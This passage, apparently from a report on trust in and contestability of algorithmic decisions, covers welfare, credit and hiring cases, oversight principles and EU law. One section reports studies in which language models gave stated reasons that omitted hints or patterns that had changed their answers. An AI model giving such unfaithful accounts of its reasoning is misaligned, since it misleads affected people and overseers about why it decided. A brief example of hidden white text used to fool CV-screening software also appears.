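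Schneier reaches a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in the character and intentions of someone you know. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably because laws and technology make them do so. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery service. He expects people to mistake AI systems for friends because the systems talk like people, although they are services that companies run for profit. He wants governments to regulate those companies and make them legally responsible for what their systems do.

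Social trust can leave people with nobody to argue with. Schneier writes that borrowers used to need a personal relationship with a banker, whereas algorithms now decide on loans and give people more options. A reader commented on the essay that this is true only for people whose loans are approved, and that those who are turned down no longer have anybody to appeal to. The banker may well have been prejudiced, but he could reconsider his decision if an applicant objected.

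Institutions can also punish the wrong people. The British courts had laws, procedures and the power to sanction, and for years they used them to convict innocent subpostmasters. Anyone who trusted the courts had good reason to think that those subpostmasters were thieves. An institution that deserves trust therefore needs some way of hearing from the people it has misjudged. Knowles and Richards welcome lawsuits by the public, which would create precedents for regulators, but their model relies mainly on auditors.

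It is also uncertain how much good institutions would improve public attitudes. In survey results in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people are more optimistic about government use of AI if they have confidence in how public bodies handle data and regulate new technology, which is consistent with good institutions improving attitudes. But in a survey of 40,960 people in 24 countries that asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, Flanders and Nungsari found that the best predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology. Confidence in government sometimes predicted a less favourable answer once their model accounted for other attitudes.

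They also cite an experiment by Molina and Sundar in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI under some conditions. Someone who distrusts benefits officials might therefore welcome an automated benefits office. Neither survey measures trust in a particular system, and both report associations rather than causes. Even so, a government can't treat public enthusiasm for AI as evidence that its own safeguards are good.

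### Building distrust into institutions

In the late 1990s the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies give people reason to trust by building distrust into their institutions. He called this the paradox of democracy. Democracies hold regular elections because leaders may turn out badly, and keep courts independent because officials may break the law. A citizen can reasonably trust a minister she has never met because there are ways to discover abuses and remove him, and because those checks give him a reason to behave.

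The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the example of the jury, which has twelve members instead of one partly because any one of them might be corrupt. This makes sense even if nobody suspects a particular juror, and jurors don't normally take it as an insult. Research collected in *Regulation and trust* (2026) likewise suggests that regulation and trust often reinforce each other.

The legal scholar Johann Laux applied this idea of institutionalised distrust to AI in 2024. Many rules rely on a human to catch a system's mistakes, but that person may lack the skill, or be tired, rushed or keen to please an employer. Laux therefore asks how to build in distrust of the overseers too.

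He distinguishes two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers can change a decision before it is made. Rotterdam's consultants had this role, since they decided about benefits after seeing the results of an investigation. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision or a system afterwards. A caseworker who always agrees with the model provides no real first-degree oversight, however many files she opens, and even an excellent appeal body can't help people whose cases never reach it.

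Laux proposes six principles for oversight. One of them, justification, requires a public body to show why it should use a system and that its human oversight works. A city could mix deliberately wrong flags in with the real ones and count how many its caseworkers catch. Rotterdam, which never found out whether its algorithm worked better than the older methods, would have failed this requirement at the start.

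Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer serves, and they apply only to second-degree oversight. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client, so a city could change its auditors every few years. The new auditors would be less competent at first because they would need time to learn the system.

Collective decisions spread responsibility over several people. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Laux points out that two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and suggests adding a third.

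Limited competence, which also applies only to second-degree oversight, means limiting an institution's powers. The Post Office, which lacked such limits, was the supposed victim of the thefts, investigated them and brought the prosecutions. Laux would like several expert bodies to oversee AI so that they can check one another.

Justiciability means that affected people can take a decision to a court or an appeal body, and accountability means that overseers answer for their failures. Meta, the owner of Facebook, pays for an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. In 2022 the board ruled on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added it to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won. As with Robodebt, these individual wins did not fix the system, and Meta left the cartoon in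 the bank until the case reached the board.

Transparency applies to human oversight as well as the model. An agency that claims to have a human in charge could publish how long its reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

Laux expects these principles to do more against bad incentives than against lack of skill. He derives them from democratic theory, so we still need to test how many errors they would prevent in a welfare office. Following them also takes time and money. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that constant demands for accountability can damage the work they are meant to protect, like repeatedly pulling up a plant to look at its roots. Sztompka had a similar worry, and thought democratic checks should be widely available but rarely used. If claimants appeal every decision a benefits office makes, they evidently don't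 trust it, even though it has safeguards.

### Healthy distrust

Laux wants distrust built into the design of institutions, whereas Paaßen and colleagues also want people to have it. They define "healthy distrust" as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. They give the example of a health insurer that uses a scoring system to predict illness and set premiums. The insurer earns more when it overestimates its customers' risk. This gives customers a reason to distrust how the insurer uses the system, even if independent agencies have certified the system, and improving the model would not remove that reason.

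On this account, trust and distrust can coexist. A customer may trust the system to predict illness correctly and still distrust how the insurer uses the prediction. Distrust can also help people think. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments by Schul and colleagues in which people in a distrustful state of mind did better than trusting people when the usual strategies didn't work.

They raise several objections to their own idea. One is that healthy distrust could stop people from using beneficial systems. They ask how long an institution should have to wait for everyone to get over their distrust, and admit that the question is especially awkward for them because their idea of healthy distrust includes gut feelings. They answer that many current uses of AI deserve the delay, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and hype.

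Waiting is easier to justify for some systems than for others. Delaying a fraud model that nobody has compared with the previous method does little harm, as far as anyone knows, whereas delaying the Swedish screening system would mean finding some cancers later. Waiting is also easier to justify if the institution uses the time to run a trial and people can name a result that would change their minds.

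Another objection is that not everyone can practise healthy distrust, because it takes knowledge, time or relevant experience. People for whom face recognition works well may never notice that it fails for others. Someone who does distrust a system may still have to go along with it because her employer requires it or she needs the benefit. Paaßen and colleagues accept that institutions and regulation are often necessary for this reason.

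### When distrust does harm

Nobody can doubt everything at once, so people who distrust one thing rely on something else. Paaßen and colleagues suggest judging distrust by what it relies on. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis may rely on long experience of the disease. The people who set fire to British phone masts in the spring of 2020 relied on rumours that 5G signals caused or spread Covid-19.

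This test is sensible but hard for people to apply to themselves, because the arsonists had sources they trusted too. It helps to ask whether any answer could satisfy the person. A subpostmaster who asked for Horizon's error logs risked finding that they showed no fault. Someone who treats each denial as further proof of a cover-up takes no such risk, and an institution can do little to answer him. But an institution can't conclude that people are unreasonable just because they reject its first answer, as the Post Office's false denials show.

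The psychologist Ruth Mayo, whose work Paaßen and colleagues discuss, calls a distrustful habit of mind a "double-edged sword" because it makes people better at resisting false information but also more likely to reject true information. Paaßen and colleagues also cite research that links populism and conspiracy theories to a lasting belief that people are exploitative.

Some people also exploit distrust. In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake once the public knows that AI can fake one. A fraudster can likewise blame a faulty algorithm. Software vendors can also benefit from distrust of officials by presenting their products as neutral replacements for them. An independent body that can examine the evidence would help in all these cases, because it can rule against the person who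 complains as well as against the institution.

### Pettit and Mouffe on the value of contestation

So far contestation has mainly been a way to find mistakes. If that were its only purpose, people would need it less as AI improved. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance would not be enough, because people also ask what right someone has to govern them with a system. He defines "legitimacy" as the belief, among people subject to power, that it is used rightfully, and thinks this belief depends partly on a credible chance to have a decision reconsidered. Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that citizens continually grant or withhold legitimacy, so it is not a fixed property of an AI system.

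Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why contestation would matter even if the software worked well. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated if someone can interfere in their lives without having to take their interests into account. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, a city that can investigate claimants on grounds they cannot challenge dominates all of them, including those it never investigates.

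Elections don't solve this problem, in Pettit's view, because a majority can ignore a minority's interests. He therefore wants citizens to be both authors, who choose the government by voting, and editors, who can object to how it uses its power. To act as editors, they need decisions that rest on stated reasons, ways to object, and an impartial forum that will respond. They won't always win, but someone who loses should be able to attribute the loss to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will that controls her life. Pettit would also keep some decisions, such as criminal sentencing policy, out of elected politicians' direct control, because politicians may give in to public anger.

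In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that reasoned discussion cannot remove conflict from politics, because people hold values that clash and every settlement shuts out some alternative. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over what liberty and equality require but accept each other's right to fight. She calls this agonism, after the Greek word for a contest. If parties and experts present a policy as the only reasonable option, the conflict remains, and people who feel shut out may turn to movements that reject democracy.

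Neither theory was written for welfare algorithms, but they suggest different institutions for a city like Rotterdam.

| | Following Pettit | Following Mouffe |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to score claimants | The council, within limits that an independent body enforces | The council, after parties have offered voters opposing positions |
| Who chooses the risk factors | An expert commission at arm's length from politicians | Elected politicians, in open debate |
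| What a claimant can do | Demand reasons and appeal to an impartial tribunal | Join other claimants and campaign against the model |
| When the dispute ends | After a fair hearing | Never for good, because opponents can reopen it |

Pettit's institutions would have been more useful to Oran, who needed his €6,000 back and waited three years for it. They are less obviously suited to his and Ceelie's other complaint, that the city should not judge vulnerable people by algorithm at all. A tribunal can find that a score was wrong or a factor unlawful, but it usually has to accept the policy behind them. Abiri similarly argues that the procedures of Meta's Oversight Board can help to legitimise how the company moderates speech, but not the fact that it has so much power over speech. Pettit could reply that his editors may contest a policy as well as its application. But they would still have to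 persuade a forum, whereas Mouffe's adversaries could try to replace the people in charge.

Mouffe's approach is risky for small, poor or unpopular groups. In 2013 Dutch media reported that Bulgarian gangs had defrauded the benefits system, and members of parliament demanded tougher checks. This was open political conflict, and parents on childcare benefits were among those it harmed. Critics also say Mouffe offers little guidance on designing institutions, so a city council would have to work out most of the details.

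A city could combine the two by giving individuals a right of appeal and deciding through politics whether to use a model. The choice of risk factors is harder to assign. Suppose counting a claimant's children makes a fraud model slightly more accurate but sends more investigators to mothers. Pettit would have reason to give this choice to a commission, so that an angry majority cannot target mothers. Mouffe would object that the commission was making a political choice and presenting it as a technical one.

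Both kinds of institution failed the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so the case doesn't settle the matter. The Council of State, an impartial forum of the sort Pettit recommends, upheld the full repayment rule until 2019. Parliament had called for toughness in 2013, though two of its members later did much to expose the result.

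## What must people know to challenge an opaque system?

In Pettit's theory, citizens can act as editors only if decisions rest on stated reasons. But a reason can be true and easy to understand yet useless to someone who wants to object.

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the following formula and accepts anyone who gets at least 60:

40 + 0.5 × annual income in thousands − 12 for a postcode with many defaults

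An applicant who earns 50,000 and lives in such a postcode scores 40 + 25 − 12 = 53, and the lender turns her down. It tells her that she would have passed if she had earned 64,000, which is true because her score would have been 40 + 32 − 12 = 60. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it states what would have to be different for the result to change.

The explanation helps the applicant satisfy the lender but gives her nothing to contest, because it leaves out the deduction for her postcode. Without that deduction, she would have scored 65 and got the loan on her present income. She might well object to losing points for her neighbours' defaults if she knew about it.

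Other information would have been more useful to her.

| What she knows | In this case | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the lender used an automated score | A computer scored her application | Ask for the score and the reasons |
| Why the lender refused her | She got 53 points, after losing 12 for her postcode | Check the facts and question the use of postcodes |
| How to get a different result | Earn 64,000 | Apply again when she earns more |
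| That the decision was wrong | The lender used her old address, and few people default at her new one | Demand the loan now |

An applicant who knows why a lender refused her has something to argue about, but not necessarily evidence that the refusal was a mistake. If people in her postcode really do default more often, the lender can reply that its formula works as intended.

The deduction also changes the result for only some applicants. Anyone in her postcode who earns 64,000 passes despite it, and anyone who earns less than 40,000 would fail without it. A neighbour on 30,000 who complained about the deduction would hear, truthfully, that it had made no difference to her result.

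### Why an absurd explanation does not prove a mistake

Recourse is advice on how to get a different result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was right, whereas someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong. They then ask what would show that a decision was wrong.

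A lender's refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the lender misjudged what its own information implied about her. A decision can be wrong in one of these ways and not the other. For example, a lender that accepts a careful borrower has judged correctly even if she later loses her job and defaults. Nobody can observe a future repayment, so most challenges have to be about the lender's judgement.

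Many researchers have hoped that explanations would expose bad judgement by clashing with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a clash with a public German dataset of 1,000 credit cases. Their model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower. (They had let the model overfit on purpose, and it was right in only 68 per cent of cases, when accepting everybody would have been right in 70. A lender's real model should produce fewer absurdities.)

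Even so, they prove that a clash of this kind shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case. A slightly adapted version of their counterexample shows why. Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose true chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its model doubles the chance of anyone below 0.5. An applicant with a true chance of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender refuses her. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and receives a loan. The refused applicant can show that the lender treats nearly identical people differently, and she is right that it made a mistake. But the mistake was accepting the other applicant, so correcting it would not get her a loan.

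Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. LIME estimates how strongly each fact about a person pushes the result up or down in cases like hers. If it finds that a higher income counts against applicants, some of the model's estimates are off, but perhaps not by enough to change anyone's decision. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost settle the result for similar people. If those facts seem like good reasons for the opposite result, the model has probably misjudged one of those people, though not necessarily the person complaining. These proofs assume that common sense is right about the case, and often it isn't. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, even if they are otherwise similar.

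Even an absurd explanation may be useful to someone challenging a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision. A man told that his application would have been approved if he had asked for 38 more could reasonably expect someone to look at it again, but not to approve it automatically.

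### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards.

The simplest challenge is to prove that the lender used wrong data. Suppose our applicant really earns 66,000 and the lender has an old payslip on file. With the right figure she scores 61. The lender can't easily refuse to change its decision, because it would have to reject its own formula. To make this argument, applicants need to see the data the lender holds on them and find out what result the model gives when that data is corrected.

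People can also offer relevant evidence that the model ignored. A student flagged by a cheating detector might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Our applicant might show that she has repaid three previous loans. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, adding more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models fall short of this ideal. The lender's formula also has no term for previous loans, so a person has to judge how much the repaid loans should count, and the applicant has to persuade that person.

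Their last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would accept her. Depending on which decision is correct, either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

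This is weaker evidence than a wrong payslip. Most of the models still refuse her, and the 30 per cent is the chance that a randomly picked model gets her case wrong, not the chance that this refusal was a mistake. It seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to grant the loan automatically. Training and checking many models would also cost the lender money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this burden, but suggest that an organisation that can't give people the means to contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate them.

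Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections, such as the complaint that using postcodes is unfair, to the large existing literature on fairness. Their approach holds lenders to their own standards, so it doesn't help much with that complaint. If postcodes predict defaults, the lender has met its own standard.

### Asking the right question

A counterfactual explanation can support an ethical or legal objection if it concerns the right factor. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose personality test results counted against him when he applied for low-skilled service jobs. Knowing that better results would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his illness explained the results and had little bearing on the work. Where the law plainly forbids the use of a characteristic, as with race in hiring, a counterfactual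 about that characteristic might be enough alone.

Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the lender can choose which one to give. Our applicant would have passed if she had earned 64,000, and also if she had lived elsewhere, but the lender would probably rather tell her about her income. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing the explanation that best serves whoever is giving it. Even a well-meaning lender may choose badly, because good advice is about things people can change, like their savings, while discrimination is usually based on things they can't, like their age or race. A system that automatically picks the most helpful advice will therefore tend to leave out the best grounds for a complaint.

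Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. An employer's model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority and still reject her if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, yet accept her if both were. With n characteristics that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to try, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Sometimes a counterfactual is useful only to someone with specialist knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whose hospital predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case means he has to avoid too much iron. He could argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him if he knew enough about diet, anaemia and his own condition to spot the problem.

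Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own questions to a model, with a case worker to help them choose. Our applicant could expose the deduction with a single query by changing only the postcode. The number of queries would have to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people. Huang and Grote also worry that well-off people would be best at using what they learned to game the system. For plain errors in the data, they recommend the much simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are correct.

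### Challenging what one does not understand

The philosopher Joel Walmsley argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020) that people can challenge a system's decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

Walmsley describes three ways to make opaque systems open to challenge. A human can treat the output as one piece of evidence among several, as a judge should with a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers can ask people during design and testing whether the results seem accurate and fair. And the system can learn from successful challenges, much as a music service learns from songs its listeners dislike. Walmsley admits that human reviewers bring their own biases and slow decisions down. He also recognizes that a defendant wants a low risk score whether or not it is accurate, so a court can't simply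 feed defendants' opinions back into the system.

Someone with payslips could disprove a Robodebt debt without having heard of income averaging, which supports his main claim. The Horizon case shows the limits of that claim, because subpostmasters could not explain their supposed shortfalls without Fujitsu's error logs. People can contest what they don't understand if they have independent proof of the facts, or if the institution has to prove its case. Otherwise, they or someone they trust must be able to inspect the system.

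Some mistakes also cannot be seen in a single case. Walmsley notes that discrimination against one person is hard to confirm because an institution can usually find another plausible reason for its decision. Discrimination against a group may show up in statistics, but individual applicants do not have those statistics.

### What people in a Dutch-led study wanted

Most of these arguments come from philosophers and computer scientists. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who might face such a decision. All of them had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands and seven in Spain.

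The scenario was based on a model Amsterdam had designed to estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. Each participant received a fictional letter from their own city warning that they had rented out their home illegally and mentioning penalties of up to €21,750. They could object by telephone within six weeks. They then saw an information sheet about the model, including a list of the factors that had raised their risk, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5".

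All 21 people first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The list of factors didn't satisfy them because it didn't identify a rule they had broken or give any evidence that they had broken it. "Don't give me these numbers," said one. Many wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had complied.

How much more information participants wanted depended on what they could do with it. People who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked. Those with a technical background asked about the data because they were concerned about privacy and bias. Generally, only people who had worked on fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development, since they knew which design choices they could challenge. Some participants also became more interested in the system when they imagined that they had never rented out their home.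 Someone with a permit can send the city a copy, but it is hard to prove that no tourists ever stayed.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, who would listen to them and could deal with unusual cases. Many also wanted help from an independent third party, whom one described as "equally informed but who did not build the system". They tended to deal with their own cases by themselves, but thought challenging the model itself would take a group, perhaps with technical experts and media attention. They agreed that it wasn't their job to correct the city's mistakes. One wanted officials to contest the model's output before sending anyone a letter, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

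These interviews are useful evidence of what people ask for, but they don't show what would help people challenge a decision successfully. None of the participants had actually received a letter, and Amsterdam had not put the model into use by January 2024. All of them had a university degree and a home to let, so they were probably better placed to object than many benefit claimants. Even so, a few said they would not have bothered to read the information sheet outside the interview, and some noticed problems with the model only because they had read the sheet.

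### Dependence on experts

If most people need someone to interpret an AI system for them, the interpreter gains power. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises this objection in *Beyond Transparency* to the idea that explanations empower citizens. Publishing a model's technical details mainly helps the specialists who can read them. Officials often can't, so they hire outside experts, frequently from the companies that build such systems. These experts decide what to simplify and what counts as bias, and the public can't easily hold them to account.

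Pamuk's example is a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to score reports of possible child abuse or neglect. The county was unusually open about it, sharing data and commissioning outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and found that staff had lessened these disparities by distrusting the predictions. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against the poor. Parents had no means of settling this dispute between experts.

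Counterfactual explanations don't require an expert, but Pamuk thinks they make people dependent on the state instead. If an algorithm's output listed what parents must change to keep their child, the parents would have little choice but to obey, whether that meant tidying the house or moving to another district. They would also have no way to judge whether the advice made sense. Each family that complied would make the model's predictions look more accurate, and so make the system harder to reform.

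Pamuk wants officials to justify whole systems in public, in terms that voters can judge. They would have to say what the system is for, how well it works, and who gains and who loses. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades after the pandemic cancelled exams, and almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected. She argues that the public could hold officials responsible because the government had explained its aims, such as limiting grade inflation, and people could see how those aims had hurt good students at large state schools. Telling each student how to get a better grade would not have revealed that harm.

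Pamuk writes about governments, but our applicant could similarly ask the lender how many people who would have repaid are refused a loan because of their postcode, and why the lender thinks this is acceptable. The answers would be more useful to a campaign against the deduction than to someone who needs a loan this month. A statistician would also have to produce them, so anyone asking would still depend partly on experts.

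Depending on an expert need not be a problem in itself, since people also depend on lawyers and doctors. Whom the expert works for matters more, and the Delft participants' wish for a helper who had not built the system is a sensible response to Pamuk's worry.

### Trade secrets

An independent expert still needs something to examine, and companies often refuse to reveal how they score people because the method is a trade secret. If they revealed it, rivals could copy it and applicants could exploit it. Walmsley mentions that a job applicant could hide the word "Oxford" in white text on a CV to fool software that favours graduates of certain universities.

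The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this conflict in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

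An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, decided that the firm had already complied. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the firm to hand over scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true.

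The CJEU ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person affected understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. A country can't impose a general rule that trade secrets come first, as Austrian law had done.

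This would be a clear improvement for our applicant. The court accepted that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which sounds close to "earn 64,000 and you pass". But she must also be able to understand which data the lender used, so a lender that mentioned her income and left out her postcode would seem to break the rule. It is harder to check whether the lender is being honest. The expert listed other people's scores for that purpose, but the regulator or court must weigh the interests involved to decide whether someone in CK's position can see them. The ruling also came more than five years after CK first won in court, in a dispute over a phone contract that cost €120 a year.

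Regulators are now working out what such explanations should contain. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). The 31-page draft covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, from online car hire to loans, and was open for comment until 26 May (PPC Land, 2026, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*). The authority has also criticised online hiring tests in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate, who can hardly challenge details they haven't seen.

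### Can a language model's stated reasons serve as evidence?

EU data protection law makes no exception for language models, so an organisation that uses one to decide on applications owes people the same explanation. This seems easy to provide, since a language model can write a fluent account of its reasons. Suppose our lender replaces its formula with a language model, and the model writes a letter telling the applicant that she was refused because of her low income.

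She should not assume that this is the real reason, or the only one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other, plausible reasons. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to newer models or to loan applications, but a model can clearly leave out something that affected its answer.

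The letter is therefore poor evidence that the postcode played no part, though it can be more useful as evidence against the lender. If it gives her income as 46,000 when she earns 50,000, she can point to the error and demand a review. If it mentions her postcode, the lender has to defend that reason or withdraw it, because the lender sent the letter in its own name. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but a tribunal can question an official about his reasons and compare them with his notes and other decisions.

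A better way to find out whether the postcode mattered is to test it. The lender or an independent examiner could run her application 100 times with her real postcode and 100 times with a different one. Repetition is necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model refused her 60 times with her real postcode and 10 times with the other, the postcode would clearly matter, whatever the letter said. The 40 acceptances with her real postcode would also be a problem for the lender because, like disagreement between equally good models, they would suggest that her refusal was partly luck.

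She can't run this test on her own because it requires the exact model version and instructions that the lender used, and the lender may have replaced both by the time she complains.

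## What rights and procedures let people challenge a decision?

A refused loan applicant can't test whether her postcode affected the decision unless the lender cooperates. Whether it has to cooperate depends on the law where she lives. Even a strong legal right is of little use to her until the lender provides a procedure for exercising it that she can follow.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes what a procedure for challenging an algorithmic decision involves. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's "use or output". Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions on the proposal that discussed appeals or redress. Most came from academics and companies, so the procedure they describe reflects what well-informed organisations expect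 of an appeal. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out many of the people whom algorithms are most likely to harm.

### An appeal step by step

An appeal starts with a decision, here the lender's refusal, and the applicant needs notice of it. She will probably get notice because she is waiting for an answer. But an employer that screens candidates with software may never reply to those it rejects, so they can't tell a refusal from a delay.

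She also needs to know that she can contest the decision. Research published by the Dutch data protection authority in April 2026 found that almost 40 per cent of the country's residents did not know they could ask for a person to step in when a computer makes a decision about them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Next, she needs an explanation so that she can decide whether to object and on what grounds. She then needs a way to object, such as a form or an address. The Australian submissions agreed that this process should be clear, but none described it in detail. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Users often received no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that the platform never replied.

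The last step is a review, which produces a new decision that the lender also has to tell her about. If a higher body can hear the case, the steps begin again.

Small failures compound in a procedure like this. If each of the five steps after the decision worked for four in five of the people who reached it, only about a third (0.8⁵) of those who wanted to object would get a proper review.

### Four choices that come before the first appeal

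If the law doesn't specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who must answer, and what kind of review follows, the lender will decide these things.

Most of the submissions supported appeals against decisions with a significant impact. An Australian consumer research body asked who would decide what counts as significant. A phone contract at €10 a month may be trivial to the company but important to someone looking for work. Microsoft wanted people to be able to challenge the whole AI system rather than just "the algorithm", and others wanted to include its design, its training data and its effects on groups. If our applicant can contest only the output, the lender will just check the sum and confirm that she scored 53. She would have to be able to contest the design to make the lender defend the postcode deduction.

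Many people lack the time or money to object. Several submissions therefore proposed letting lawyers and other groups act for them, or allowing class actions, which also suit cases where a system harms people because of a group they belong to. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria wanted to include people an algorithm might affect in future.

Deciding who must answer a challenge is hardest when several organisations contribute to a decision. If a lender buys its scores from a credit agency, the lender may say it can't change the score, and the agency may say it didn't refuse anyone a loan. One group of academics proposed holding responsible whoever has the power to fix the problem or pay compensation.

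A review can be internal, by the organisation that made the decision, or external, by a body such as a regulator, tribunal or court. An internal reviewer can usually reverse the decision faster. An external reviewer has less reason to defend the decision, but courts are slow and expensive. The software company Adobe pointed out that even internal reviews could burden small businesses.

### Fixed rules and open standards

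*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies rights to contest along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A contestation rule sets out the details in advance, such as the form of a complaint and the deadline for answering it. A contestation standard lets people contest a decision but leaves others to work out the procedure later.

The second axis is whether the law gives the applicant only a procedural right to a hearing or also a substantive right, which sets a standard she and the reviewer can use to judge whether the decision was wrong.

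One of their case studies, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, combines fixed rules with substantive grounds. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles. The Act also lists what counts as a billing error, including a charge for goods that never arrived. The EU's "right to be forgotten", another of their cases, gives grounds for removing a search result, such as information that is no longer relevant, but leaves much of the procedure to search engines such as Google.

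Fixed rules are easier to enforce because anyone can tell whether a company has missed a deadline. But a company can meet every deadline and still reject every objection. Standards adapt better to different decisions, but they let the company design its own appeals. Our applicant would probably suffer most from the lack of substantive grounds for a challenge. A fast, courteous review could confirm that the lender had applied its postcode deduction correctly, and she would need another area of law, such as discrimination law, to argue that the deduction itself was wrong.

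### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This goes further than a right of appeal. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions the article's nickname, the "Kafka provision".

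An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Tax and benefits offices will often rely on such a law, so a claimant's right to contest an automated decision depends heavily on national legislation. Countries can also restrict GDPR rights by law for aims that include taxation and social security.

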